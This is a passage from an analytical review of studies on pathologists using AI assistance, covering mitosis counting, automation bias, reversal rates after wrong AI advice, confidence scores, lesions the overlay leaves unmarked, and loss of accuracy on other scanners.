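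The boxes around cells seem to have been much less reliable than the areas. In an earlier test on slides from the same hospital, the software found 44% of the mitotic figures, and only 28% of its detections were correct. Software with this error rate can still rank areas usefully if its mistakes are spread fairly evenly, because the area with the most mitotic figures will tend to have the most detections. This supports the researchers' view that the benefit came mainly from finding hotspots. But the readers saw areas and boxes together, so this experiment can't separate their effects, whereas the dog study could.

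Simmat and colleagues used slides from past cases, and the scores did not affect any patient, although the paper's title refers to routine practice. The study had only two readers, both from one hospital, and the software company Primaa is among the paper's affiliations.

Readers' memory of a slide is a particular problem when they choose the area to count. *Augmenting Pathologists with NaviPath* (2023) describes the design of a tool that guides pathologists across a slide. During that work, pathologists could recognise a tumour by its outline and recall its hotspots even after several months, so the study gave its 15 readers different slides with and without the tool. In the Simmat study, a reader who remembered an area the AI had shown could have returned to it in the later unaided session, which would make the AI look less helpful than it was.

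### Better hotspots and old cutoffs

If software finds areas with more dividing cells than pathologists do, counts will rise even when the tumours are the same. Aubreville and colleagues point out that researchers set today's cutoffs using manual counts, which may have missed the areas with the most dividing cells. The cutoffs may need to change, since a tumour that crosses one only because AI found a better area may not behave like the tumours that originally defined the higher grade.

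The shape of the counting area can also change a tumour's grade. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing mitosis quantification and detection in meningiomas with computational digital pathology*, studied 19 slides of meningioma, a common brain tumour for which pathologists count over ten adjoining fields. Their program tries every connected path of ten square fields and picks the one with the most mitotic figures. On one slide, this path contained 19 figures, while the best rectangle of ten fields contained 14 and the best straight lines 9 and 11. The program's counts would have moved two of the 19 slides up a grade, one with a count of 4 and the other with 21.

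The program applies the counting rule for meningiomas more thoroughly than a person could, but this doesn't make the higher grades more correct, because a thorough enough search will often find a high count. Choosing the ten fields with the most dividing cells, without requiring the fields to touch, would have put all 19 slides above the cutoff for grade 2.

Comparing counts with patients' outcomes is a better way to decide which count to use. *Applicability of mitotic figure counting by deep learning*, published in February 2026, compared fully automatic counts with outcomes for 14,571 patient samples from seven types of cancer. More mitotic figures per square millimetre were associated with worse outcomes in every type except colorectal cancer. The analysis supports automatic counts as a measure of risk, but it doesn't test what a pathologist adds by reviewing them. Pathologists still count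 by hand in routine practice, according to a June 2026 review, *Recent Advances in Automated Mitosis Detection in Digital Pathology*.

### Measuring reliance on the AI

*Majority voting of doctors improves appropriateness of AI reliance in pathology* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a second meningioma paper from the same group, examines how readers respond to advice on individual cells. Its 32 participants (12 specialist pathologists, 6 general pathologists, 10 residents and 4 medical students) read 48 images, each the size of one high-power field, with 88 mitotic figures in total. They first read the images unaided in early 2023. After a three-month washout, they read them again with AI, in random order and flipped or rotated. Two residents and a specialist had set the reference standard with the help of the phosphohistone H3 stain.

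In the aided round, readers could switch the AI's boxes on and off, adjust its sensitivity and open a card explaining each suggestion. The researchers excluded three participants from the analysis because they hardly used the AI. Of the other 29, eight kept the boxes off most of the time and switched them on briefly for each image, which resembles a second read they devised themselves. Just over half of the 29 mostly chose the highest sensitivity, which shows the most boxes. The explanations had little chance to help, because fourteen readers never opened one and the rest looked for about four seconds on average.

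The researchers used two measures to separate good reliance on the AI from bad. Relative AI reliance is the share of cells that the reader got right with the AI's help, among those that the reader first got wrong and the AI got right. Relative self-reliance is the share of cells on which the reader stayed correct, among those that the reader first got right and the AI got wrong.

For example, suppose a reader working alone misjudges 20 cells that the AI classifies correctly, and correctly judges 10 others that the AI misclassifies. If the reader corrects 16 of the 20 errors with AI, relative AI reliance is 16/20, or 0.80. If the reader keeps the right answer on 7 of the other 10 cells, relative self-reliance is 7/10, or 0.70. This reader has gained 16 correct answers and lost 3. With a less accurate model, the same two scores could mean a net loss, because there would be fewer cells where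 the AI could correct the reader and more where it could mislead them.

In the experiment, relative AI reliance averaged 0.78 and relative self-reliance 0.74. When an unaided reader had been right and the AI was wrong, the aided answer was therefore wrong about a quarter of the time. (In a different pathology task, wrong AI advice overturned correct first assessments at a frequency of about 7%, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026).)

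Some of these changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. The two answers were months apart, and pathologists change their minds about difficult cells even without advice. After the unaided round, each reader also received a personal report showing where they had disagreed with the reference standard, and could consult it for two weeks. Corrections they made because of the report would look like good use of the AI.

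### Voting among aided pathologists

Gu and colleagues then tested whether several aided readers would do better than one. For each group size, they drew 100 random groups from the 29 readers and kept the cells that more than half of the readers in a group had marked. The readers never met or discussed the images.

With three readers, precision (the share of marked cells that really are dividing) rose from 0.824 to 0.902. Recall, another name for sensitivity, rose from 0.817 to 0.843. The group's meningioma paper from January 2024 gives results for 41 unaided readers on the same images, so it is possible to compare voting with and without AI. The last two columns are approximate conversions into numbers of cells:

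| Who decides | Precision | Recall | Figures found, of 88 | False calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unaided reader | 0.750 | 0.667 | 59 | 20 |
| Three unaided readers, voting | 0.897 | 0.699 | 62 | 7 |
| One aided reader | 0.824 | 0.817 | 72 | 15 |
| Three aided readers, voting | 0.902 | 0.843 | 74 | 8 |
| AI alone | 0.961 | 0.841 | 74 | 3 |

Voting and AI help with different errors. Readers tend to make different false calls, so voting removes about two thirds of them when readers work without AI and nearly half when they work with it. Voting does little for dividing cells that most readers miss, but the AI's marks draw readers' attention to many of these.

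A vote among three aided readers found about as many mitotic figures as the AI alone and made more false calls. On these images, neither the vote nor the single aided reader improved on accepting the AI's answer. The AI had an advantage because it had learned from part of the same annotation project that supplied the reference standard. It also did slightly worse in the January paper, with a precision of 0.920 and a recall of 0.830, when the researchers ran it repeatedly on flipped and rotated images. A model can do much worse on slides from another laboratory, and checking by pathologists is meant to guard against that, but the experiment didn't test whether voting would help there.

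The statistical support for groups of three is also mixed. Their gain in precision was not significant (p = 0.715), although the gain for groups of five or more was. Recall did not differ significantly at any group size. Both reliance scores improved significantly for groups of three, with relative self-reliance reaching 0.96. But the tests treat 100 overlapping groups from the same few readers as independent observations, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The reliance scores for groups also start from the group's unaided vote instead of one reader's answers, so they cover a different set of cells.

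Voting works only if most readers don't make the same mistake. In this experiment, the AI's false marks misled some readers but seldom a majority. In the stomach cancer experiment, however, at least five of the six pathologists accepted each of three false marks. Any three of those six would have included at least two who accepted the mark, so a vote among three would have confirmed all three errors.

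The extra time is easier to estimate. Reading the 48 images took an average of 23 minutes with AI and 25 minutes without it, a difference that was not significant. Three aided readers would therefore need about 69 minutes in total. For a standard count of ten fields, that is roughly 14 minutes of pathologists' time instead of 5 for one reader, not counting any delay in finding colleagues who are free.

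A laboratory could get most of the benefit with less work. If two readers agree on a cell, a third can't change the result, so the third needs to look only at the disputed cells. Researchers who label images for training AI already work this way. A laboratory could also reserve extra readers for tumours whose count is close to a cutoff, since a few cells more or less would not change the grade of other tumours.

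## When the AI was wrong

In the meningioma experiment, pathologists abandoned about a quarter of their correct answers on cells that the AI had misclassified. Other researchers have looked for the same effect in whole diagnoses and in estimates of how much tumour an image contains, but they mostly showed readers a suggested diagnosis or a number, sometimes with a heatmap, rather than outlines around suspicious tissue. A pathologist can check an outline by examining the tissue inside it, as readers did when they dismissed LYNA's false marks on lymph nodes, but a label for a whole slide doesn't show where to look. Results with labels may therefore not apply to outlines, and they provide little evidence about lesions that an overlay leaves unmarked.

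### Gains and losses that cancel out

Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, tested software that distinguishes hepatocellular carcinoma from cholangiocarcinoma, the two most common cancers that start in the liver. The distinction can decide whether a patient qualifies for a transplant. Eleven pathologists, three of them trainees, read 80 slides twice, at least two weeks apart. They had AI help with half of the slides in the first session and the other half in the second. To get this help, a pathologist cropped and uploaded a square of tumour half a millimetre wide. The software returned a probability for each cancer, with heatmaps of the areas in the square that best fitted each diagnosis.

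The pathologists were right in 790 of 880 readings without AI (89.8%) and 804 of 880 with it (91.4%), a difference that could well be chance (p = 0.184). But this overall result combined two large, opposite effects. AI help multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 4.289 when the software's prediction was right, and cut them to about a quarter (a factor of 0.253) when it was wrong.

Odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so a pathologist with 90% accuracy has odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 4.289 gives 38.6 to 1, or about 97% accuracy, while multiplying them by 0.253 gives 2.3 to 1, or about 69%.

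The software was right for 741 of the 880 readings and wrong for 139. Suppose the pathologists working alone were right in 85% of those 139. The odds ratios then give roughly these results:

| Software's prediction | Readings | Correct without AI | Correct with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 741 | 672 | 724 | +52 |
| Wrong | 139 | 118 | 82 | −36 |
| Total | 880 | 790 | 806 | +16 |

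The calculation is approximate because the odds ratios come from a statistical model that also adjusts for differences between readers and slides. Still, its net gain of 16 is close to the 14 the researchers observed. On these figures, a wrong prediction reduced accuracy by 26 percentage points, while a right one raised it by only 7 because most readings would have been right anyway. The software was right 84% of the time in this experiment. If readers responded the same way to less accurate software, the losses would outweigh the gains once it was right less than about 79% of the time.

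The overall gain became significant (p = 0.045) when the researchers excluded two pathologists whose experience did not fit the study's categories. These two had been the most accurate group without AI, with 155 of 160 readings correct, but fell to 149 with it, so excluding them removed some of the harm from the average. The effects of right and wrong predictions held at every level of experience, so specialist training did not fully protect readers.

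Readers could also contribute to the software's errors because they chose the tissue it analysed. A pathologist who cropped an unrepresentative area might get a wrong prediction that seemed to confirm a wrong first impression. An overlay that scores the whole slide avoids this problem.

Meyer and colleagues studied reliance on AI in an online Gleason grading experiment in 2022. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management*, a 2024 review, describes the study as small-scale and reports that pathologists were willing to trust the AI regardless of its accuracy. Recruitment was weak, and people who volunteer for an online study of AI may be more open to its advice than their colleagues. Readers in the other experiments rejected a good deal of wrong advice, so the finding does not mean that pathologists copy whatever they see. The same review describes another study in which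 pathologists regarded false alerts as useful warnings because the highlighted areas needed a closer look and extra stains.

### Wrong labels in the PulmoFoundation trial

The most detailed counts come from a study of a much more accurate model, PulmoFoundation. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it with four senior and four junior pathologists at a hospital in Guangzhou. The pathologists were shown only the model's predicted diagnosis for each case, with no marks on the tissue and no probability. Each pathologist read 658 cases with and without this label, four weeks apart, and half of the pathologists began with the label.

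The cases covered four questions: whether a lung tumour had started in the lung or spread there, whether tissue frozen during surgery was malignant, which of two common types a lung cancer belonged to, and where a metastasis had come from. Accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%. The label was wrong for 15 cases, which makes 120 of the 5,264 aided readings. The published figures can be arranged to show what happened to every pair of readings:

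| Without AI → with AI | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 4,327 | 22 |
| Right → wrong | 20 | 12 |
| Wrong → right | 473 | 4 |
| Wrong → wrong | 324 | 82 |
| Total | 5,144 | 120 |

When the label was wrong, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched it in 93 of 120 readings (77.5%). Guo and colleagues describe this as adopting the wrong label, but in 81 of the 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. Of those 81 readings, 36 were on the three questions with only two possible answers, so the pathologist had already given the same answer as the wrong label. The other 45 were on the fourth question, the origin of a metastasis, where pathologists chose from five sites and the label could have moved them from one wrong answer to another.

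The 12 readings that went from right to wrong are a better measure of harm, but the percentage depends on what they are compared with:

- They are 0.2% of all aided readings. This is the rate of harm in the trial, and it is low mainly because the label was seldom wrong.
- They are 10% of the readings with a wrong label. Most of the readers in this group had no correct diagnosis to lose.
- They are 35% of the 34 readings in which the label was wrong and the pathologist had been right alone. This is the reversal rate, which measures how well readers held on to a correct diagnosis.

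The reversal rate is uncertain because it comes from 34 readings of at most 15 cases. Even if the readings were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 21% to 52%. The rate varied by question, from none of three readings for frozen tissue to four of six for cancer type, but there were too few readings to compare the questions.

As in the meningioma experiment, some of these 12 changes might have happened without any advice. Readers abandoned a correct diagnosis in only 0.5% of the readings where the label was right, but the comparison is unfair because those cases were easier and the label supported the diagnosis. A third reading without AI would have shown how often readers change their answers on the difficult cases.

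The table also shows that readers did not always follow the label. When the label was right and they had been wrong without it, they corrected the mistake in 473 of 797 readings (59%) and stayed wrong in the other 324. These missed corrections outnumber the 12 reversals by 27 to 1, so a warning that made readers more sceptical of every label could easily lose more correct diagnoses than it saved.

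Six of the eight readers were authors of the paper, and two of them helped design the study. Readers who know a model well may trust it more than other pathologists would, or may know better when to doubt it.

### How to calculate the harm

The harm from wrong advice depends on three quantities: how often the AI is wrong, how often the pathologist would have been right in those cases, and how often wrong advice reverses a right diagnosis. In the PulmoFoundation trial, they give

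1,000 × 0.023 × 0.28 × 0.35 ≈ 2.3 reversals per 1,000 readings.

The gain from right advice has the same structure. It is the share of readings in which the AI is right, times the share of those in which the pathologist would have been wrong, times the share of those mistakes that the pathologist corrects:

1,000 × 0.977 × 0.155 × 0.59 ≈ 90 corrections per 1,000 readings.

The AI made the readers in the trial more accurate, but it could make pathologists elsewhere less accurate even if they responded to its advice in the same way. Suppose the AI at another hospital is wrong in 10% of cases, and the pathologists alone are right in 80% of those. If they follow wrong advice as often as the trial's readers did, they will reverse 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.35 = 28 correct diagnoses per 1,000 cases. Suppose also that, working alone, they are wrong in only 3% of the cases the AI gets right, perhaps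 because they can order extra stains. At the trial's rate of correction, they will gain 1,000 × 0.90 × 0.03 × 0.59 ≈ 16 correct diagnoses, for a net loss of 12.

PulmoFoundation's errors did little damage partly because pathologists often misread the same cases without AI. Unaided, they were right in only 28% of the readings where the model's label was wrong, compared with 83% of all readings. A model that fails on cases people find easy, perhaps because of an unfamiliar scanner, would put many more correct diagnoses at risk. Pathologists might also notice such errors more easily, so they could abandon a smaller share of their correct diagnoses.

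The calculation leaves out one kind of harm. In 81 readings, a pathologist who was wrong without AI was also wrong with it, giving the incorrect diagnosis on the label. These readings don't count as harm in the trial because the diagnosis did not go from right to wrong. In a hospital, an unsure pathologist might have asked a colleague or ordered a stain, and agreement from the AI could make that seem unnecessary. Readers in the trial rated their confidence at an average of 9.1 out of 10 with AI and 8.3 without it. The rise in accuracy mostly justified this increase, but the averages don't show how confident readers were when both they and the label were wrong.

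### Missed cancers despite a confidence score

*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which eight pathologists from different French hospitals read 115 biopsies of the larynx with and without AI, at least two weeks apart and in random order. With AI, they saw a diagnosis and a measure of the model's confidence. They classified each biopsy as invasive carcinoma, high-grade or low-grade dysplasia (precancerous change), or no dysplasia. No antibody stain settles these distinctions, so pathologists rely on how the tissue looks.

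The screen showed the model's predicted class, a percentage confidence score and a tag reading high or low. Readers could also switch on a heatmap of the areas that most influenced the prediction. The confidence score depends on the gap between the probabilities of the model's two most likely classes. A slide with probabilities of 45% for carcinoma and 40% for high-grade dysplasia would get a low score.

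The experiment included 39 carcinomas, for a total of 312 readings in each condition. Sensitivity for carcinoma rose from 82.7% to 88.8%, as the number of readings that missed a carcinoma fell from 54 to 35. The paper reports this as significant (p = 0.029), but the test was one-sided and looked only for an improvement. A two-sided test, the usual choice when AI could also do harm, would double the p-value to 0.058. The gain is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than the published value suggests.

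Pathologists missed carcinoma in 35 readings with AI, and in 19 of these the model was wrong too. All 19 were on the same six slides, and the model's confidence was low on each. On some slides the tissue was crushed or cut at an angle, and on one the carcinoma lay beneath a normal-looking surface. In five of the 19 readings, the same pathologist had recognised the carcinoma without AI.

The model's sensitivity of 84.6% means that it missed six of the 39 carcinomas, so these slides account for all of its misses. The eight readers produced 48 readings of these slides with AI. They missed the carcinoma in 19 and correctly overruled the model in the other 29. If they had also been right without AI in all 29, they reversed five of 34 correct unaided diagnoses, or 15%. If some of the 29 had been wrong without AI, the rate was higher. A reversal rate of at least 15% is compatible with the 35% in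 the lung trial, since both rates come from few slides.

Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues report that less experienced readers disregarded the low confidence scores. On slides with carcinoma, a recently certified pathologist and a community pathologist without specialist training in head and neck disease followed the model's predictions of low-grade dysplasia or no dysplasia. Two head and neck specialists also missed carcinomas on these slides, but both called the tissue high-grade dysplasia, a less dangerous mistake because it is closer to the truth. One of them had rejected the model's suggestion of low-grade dysplasia. The difference between specialists and less experienced readers is plausible, but it rests on a few readings by four people.

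The model's confidence did not consistently indicate when it was wrong. The model wrongly called three high-grade dysplasias carcinoma, two of them with high confidence, and the pathologists corrected all three. But in 15 readings, the pathologists chose high-grade dysplasia when the model had correctly called carcinoma, with high confidence in 12 of them.

Over the whole experiment, readers disagreed with the model in about 32% of readings, but they were correcting a model mistake in only about 30% of those disagreements. The frequent disagreement shows that readers used their own judgement. It doesn't show that they could tell when the model was wrong.

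### Estimating the percentage of tumour cells

Three papers report on a single experiment with 28 participants: 25 pathologists, two residents and one other member of pathology staff. They estimated the percentage of cells in an image that were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour. Direct DNA sequencing, a common method, requires at least 25%.

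Participants judged 20 small images of tissue, first alone and then, after two weeks, with AI. The screen showed the AI's percentage and one example each of a tumour cell and a normal cell. Participants could also switch on coloured dots that marked the detected cells. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown and blurred after three quarters of that time. The AI was accurate on about half of the images and made sizeable errors on many of the rest.

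In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) found that participants moved from the correct side of the 25% line to the wrong side, when the AI was also on the wrong side, in 38 of 560 aided estimates (about 7%).

The 7% understates how often wrong advice misled participants who had been right alone, because it is a share of all 560 estimates. That total includes estimates where the AI was right and estimates where the participant had been wrong to begin with, and neither kind could have produced this error. For example, if the AI had been on the wrong side for five of the 20 images, participants would have made 140 estimates with wrong advice. If they had been right alone in 100 of these, the reversal rate would have been 38%.

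The 7% figure is not an error rate for patients. The researchers chose varied and often difficult images, and the AI performed poorly on many of them. Participants also had no clinical information and could not see the rest of the slide. A different set of images or a better model would change the figure.

On average, AI brought the estimates closer to the truth. Without a countdown, the mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. But following the AI did more harm than good at the 25% line, where a decision changes. Participants followed it across that line 67 times, which improved the result 29 times and made it worse 38 times.

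### Why advice pulls estimates towards it

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) uses the same data to measure anchoring, the pull of a number on a person's own estimate. In the researchers' statistical model of the final estimate, the participant's earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. If a participant estimated 20% alone and the AI estimated 40%, the final estimate would be about 0.55 × 20 + 0.44 × 40 = 29%, ignoring the model's constant term. The participant would have crossed the 25% line without copying the AI's estimate.

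Giving advice nearly half the weight can be reasonable, because averaging two independent estimates often reduces error. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites research in which a weight of about one half is sensible. But participants did not discount bad advice enough. They gave the AI's number a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own initial estimate, and still gave it 0.30 when it was further away.

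Participants could evidently tell good advice from bad to some extent, but this comparison may exaggerate how well they did so. Someone whose first estimate was far off might improve on a second attempt without any help, which would look like following good advice.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) is about false confirmation, in which the AI repeats a mistake the person has already made. When the AI's number was within 15 percentage points of the participant's own wrong estimate, and wrong in the same direction, its weight was 0.60, compared with 0.43 when the two were further apart. Participants also rated their confidence higher when the AI shared their error, at 3.87 out of 5 compared with 3.24.

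The difference in confidence is easier to interpret than the difference in weights, because when the AI and the participant give nearly the same number, it is hard to separate their effects on the final answer statistically. The analysis also included only cases in which the final estimate was wrong, so it excluded cases in which participants corrected a shared error. Even so, the result suggests that agreement with an AI can make a person more confident in a mistake, a kind of harm that the lung trial's count of reversals leaves out.

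### Time pressure and experience

There were 19 reversals in 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 in 280 without it. The errors in these reversals averaged 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but individual errors varied so widely that a difference of this size between two groups of 19 could easily be chance.

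There is stronger evidence that people rely more on the AI when rushed. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 with the countdown (p = 0.017). The increase is modest, and a ten-second timer for one small image is a poor match for the pressure pathologists face from a backlog of unread cases. However, when the AI agreed with a wrong first estimate, that agreement was less strongly linked to the final answer under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that rushed participants followed the AI more in general, whether or not it agreed with them.

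Reliance fell by 0.06 for each step up a four-level scale of professional experience, so a participant with more than 15 years' experience would score about 0.18 lower than one with less than five, though only two participants had less than five. Lower reliance isn't always an advantage, since an experienced pathologist may reject good advice along with bad.

In the lung trial, junior pathologists' accuracy rose by 12.5 percentage points with AI, compared with 4.4 for senior pathologists. Keeping AI from inexperienced readers because they are easier to mislead would therefore deny it to the group it helped most.

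### Do the proposed remedies work?

Evidence that confidence scores help readers catch AI errors is weak. In the larynx experiment, all six carcinomas that the AI missed had a low-confidence tag, and readers still made 19 errors on them. Kiani and colleagues' readers saw a probability with every prediction and were still much less accurate when the prediction was wrong. The scores may have prevented some errors, but neither experiment compared readers who saw a score with readers who saw only the prediction.

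The lung trial shows why a warning based on the model's confidence is hard to use even when that confidence is informative. After the trial, Guo and colleagues sorted the cases into three groups by the model's confidence, which the pathologists had not seen. All 15 wrong labels were in the lowest-confidence group. But that group contained 242 cases, so a warning on every one would have been justified only about once in 16 times, and readers might soon have learned to ignore it.

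In the low-confidence group, the pathologists' accuracy rose from 77% to 87% with AI, a net gain of about 195 correct readings. Hiding the uncertain labels would have prevented 12 reversals but lost all of this gain. A stricter cutoff might catch most of the errors with fewer false warnings, but it would have to be set on one group of cases and tested on another.

There is even less direct evidence for training. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues recommend teaching pathologists to use confidence scores, and Rosbach and colleagues suggest courses, videos and simulation games about cognitive biases. Neither group tested whether such training reduces errors. Readers in the larynx experiment had already received a video tutorial and a written guide, but some still followed low-confidence predictions. Instruction in using a tool therefore has limits, but practice at spotting its mistakes could work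 better. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning some pathologists to practise on cases with planted AI errors, then comparing their reversal rate with that of the others.

One way to make pathologists think independently is to have them record a diagnosis before they see the AI's. *Stuck on Suggestions* recommends research on such measures, known as cognitive forcing, but does not test any. Kiani and colleagues' experiment came closest, because readers had to examine the slide and choose an area before they saw a prediction. However, they did not have to commit to a diagnosis, and wrong predictions still misled them.

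Readers in the Paige Prostate study recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output, but the published results cannot show whether this helped them resist wrong advice. The FDA-authorised workflow adds a firmer safeguard by allowing the AI only to make a pathologist more suspicious. This stops pathologists from withdrawing a cancer diagnosis on the AI's advice, but it leaves false alarms uncorrected.

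Even a perfect method of protecting first diagnoses would have limited effect when people and AI find the same cases difficult. In the lung trial, it could have saved the 12 readings that went from right to wrong, but not the 82 that were wrong both times. Majority voting has the same limit. Cases that both people and AI find difficult need new evidence, such as another stain, which readers in the trial could not order. *Artificial Intelligence in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, a 2026 review, finds that few prospective studies of pathologists have tested rules for when to send a doubtful case for further review.

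Whether or not recording the first diagnosis changes pathologists' behaviour, a laboratory that keeps it with the AI's output and the final diagnosis can compare all three with the results of later stains or surgery. It can also calculate its own reversal rate instead of using one from an experiment.

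## Cancer outside the marked areas

A pathologist can examine a false mark and reject it, but can find an unmarked lesion only by searching the rest of the tissue. Overlays save time partly by shortening that search. In the bladder cancer experiment, for example, one pathologist averaged under five seconds per negative slide without marks.

A pathologist who rejects a false mark sees that the software can be wrong. But one who passes over an unmarked lesion usually gets no sign of the mistake, and may trust the software more because the slide seemed to go well.

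### The case that LYNA left open

Steiner and colleagues warned readers in the LYNA experiment that the software could miss tumour. But every slide with tumour had at least one outline, so they said they could not assess whether readers would miss tumour by relying on the absence of marks.

Steiner and colleagues also suspected that readers saved time on negative slides only because they had come to trust the software during the sessions. If so, the same trust that saves time also creates the risk of missing an unmarked lesion, and the readers who save the most time may be the most likely to miss one.

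### A formula for aided sensitivity

The effect of unmarked lesions on a pathologist's overall sensitivity depends on three quantities: the share of lesions that the software marks (*s*), the share of marked lesions that the pathologist detects (*a*), and the share of unmarked lesions that the pathologist detects (*b*). Together they give

aided sensitivity = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

In an invented example, pathologists detect 95% of marked micrometastases and 40% of unmarked ones. If the software marks 95% of micrometastases, aided sensitivity is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.40, or 92%. If it marks 80%, aided sensitivity falls to 84%. Pathologists in the LYNA study found 83% without help, so an overlay that clearly improves detection in one laboratory could be nearly useless in another where it marks fewer micrometastases. If it marked less than about 78%, pathologists would do worse with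 the overlay than without it.

The last column below shows what would happen if pathologists searched unmarked tissue as well as they did before, and so still found 83% of unmarked lesions:

| Share of lesions marked | Aided sensitivity if *b* = 0.40 | Aided sensitivity if *b* = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92% | 94% |
| 80% | 84% | 93% |
| 60% | 73% | 90% |

In the top row, the total changes by only two percentage points when readers become much less vigilant. The average result in a study of accurate software can therefore be good even if the readers have almost stopped searching unmarked tissue.

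A low value of *b* isn't always caused by the overlay, because the lesions that software misses may also be hard for people to find. The right baseline is how often unaided pathologists find those same lesions. If they find only half of them, a *b* of 0.40 means that the overlay lowered detection of these lesions by 10 percentage points, not 43.

Experiments of the usual size can't measure *b*. The LYNA set had 19 micrometastases. If software marks 95% of such lesions, a set of 19 will contain about one unmarked lesion on average, and 38% of such sets will contain none. Adding readers doesn't help much, since six readings of one lesion mostly show how difficult that lesion is. A set would need about 400 micrometastases to include 20 unmarked ones. Even then, if a pathologist found 8 of the 20, the 95% confidence interval for *b* would run from about 19% to 64%. Steiner and colleagues assume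 that micrometastases occur in 5% to 10% of clinical cases, so collecting 400 would take 4,000 to 8,000 cases.

Larger studies have also found few cancers that the AI missed. *Development and external validation of a transfer learning-based system* covered 1,418 slides from colorectal cancer diagnosis, and the AI missed only one. The counts in *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases in sentinel lymph nodes* show that the algorithm in the CONFIDENT-B hospital trial detected 50 of the 51 micrometastases and macrometastases in the trial's two arms. The pathologist also missed the remaining one, but it lay in tissue burnt during surgery and was visible only with IHC, so a longer search of the H&E slide would not have found it. The pathologist overlooked another micrometastasis that the software had outlined, so *a* is below 1 as well.

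Researchers could get an answer faster by choosing the slides deliberately. They could collect archived slides on which the software missed tumour, or hide the marks on a random selection of lesions that the software found. Random hiding gives a cleaner comparison because the marked and unmarked lesions would be equally difficult on average, but it leaves out the unusual lesions that software misses in practice.

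### New laboratories and unfamiliar tumours

The share of lesions a model marks varies with the slides it is used on. In *Generalization of Deep Learning in Digital Pathology*, Jarkman, Karlberg and colleagues (2022) tested a lymph node model trained on slides from five centres on slides from their own hospital in Linköping, Sweden. They scored it by the average share of individual tumours it found at six settings, ranging from one false mark per four tumour-free slides to eight per slide. The model scored 0.838 on the CAMELYON16 test slides. On the Linköping slides, it scored 0.744 for sentinel nodes and 0.503 for nodes from axillary dissections, in which the surgeon removes as many nodes as possible from the armpit.

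The drop on sentinel nodes could be due to chance. The drop on dissections was statistically significant (p = 0.012), but its size is very uncertain because the confidence interval for the score ran from 0.20 to 0.91.

The mix of cancers partly explains this. Lobular carcinoma, the second most common type of breast cancer, accounted for about a third of the Linköping test slides but only 12% of the CAMELYON16 ones. Without the lobular cases, the model did about as well on Linköping's sentinel nodes (0.844) as on the CAMELYON16 slides (0.820), but it still scored only 0.594 on the dissections. Dissected nodes often come from patients who have already had armpit surgery, and the model misclassified the resulting fat necrosis and reactions to foreign material as tumour. On 259 tumour-free slides from dissections, it made about 35 false detections per slide.

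Raising the threshold would have reduced the many false marks but left more tumour unmarked. The score of 0.503 reflects that trade-off, so it doesn't mean the model would leave half of all tumours unmarked at every threshold.

Retraining with local slides cut false detections to 1.3 per slide and raised the score on dissections to 0.758, although the rise was not statistically significant. Jarkman and colleagues then checked the retrained model's output on 68 slides. The model recognised every positive slide, but on five slides it left between one and seven micrometastasis-sized areas unmarked. None of these omissions changed a slide's overall diagnosis. The model also detected a micrometastasis on a slide that the hospital had reported as negative.

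More recent tests show that the problem persists. *Detection of basal cell carcinoma on whole-slide images from Mohs micrographic surgery* (2026) tested a skin cancer model on slides from other hospitals. The model missed one positive case in the developers' own test set, and that case contained very little tumour. It missed 22 in the set from Radboud, a Dutch hospital. Specialists reviewed the 22 and found only tiny deposits in 6, but clearly detectable tumour in the other 16. The researchers suggest that a different scanner and cutting methods, and older glass slides, may be responsible.

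Those 16 cases are more worrying than the burnt micrometastasis in CONFIDENT-B. A pathologist who looked at the tumour in these cases would probably have recognised it, but the lack of a mark might discourage them from looking.

An unfamiliar tumour type can have a similar effect even when the laboratory stays the same. *Computer assisted diagnosis of lymph node metastases* reports sensitivities of 99.5% and 100% in two groups of patients with ordinary colorectal adenocarcinoma, but 87.2% for mucinous and signet-ring cancers, which look different under the microscope. If we use these figures as estimates of *s* and keep *a* at 0.95 and *b* at 0.40, aided sensitivity falls from about 95% to 88%.

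Training on more slides has not solved the scanner problem. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) examined five foundation models, large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks. In most of them, the internal descriptions of slides grouped by scanner instead of by specimen. An extra training step reduced the effect.

*Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* (2026) suggests how large the loss can be, though its model checks how tissue was preserved and doesn't look for cancer. Accuracy was 89% at the hospital that supplied the training slides and 81% on a different scanner from the same manufacturer, but 56% and 50% on scanners from two other manufacturers. The model still ranked those slides better than chance, so some of the loss probably came from a threshold that no longer suited the scores. A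 laboratory that wants to know *s* therefore has to measure it on its own slides, at the threshold it plans to use.

### Where pathologists look

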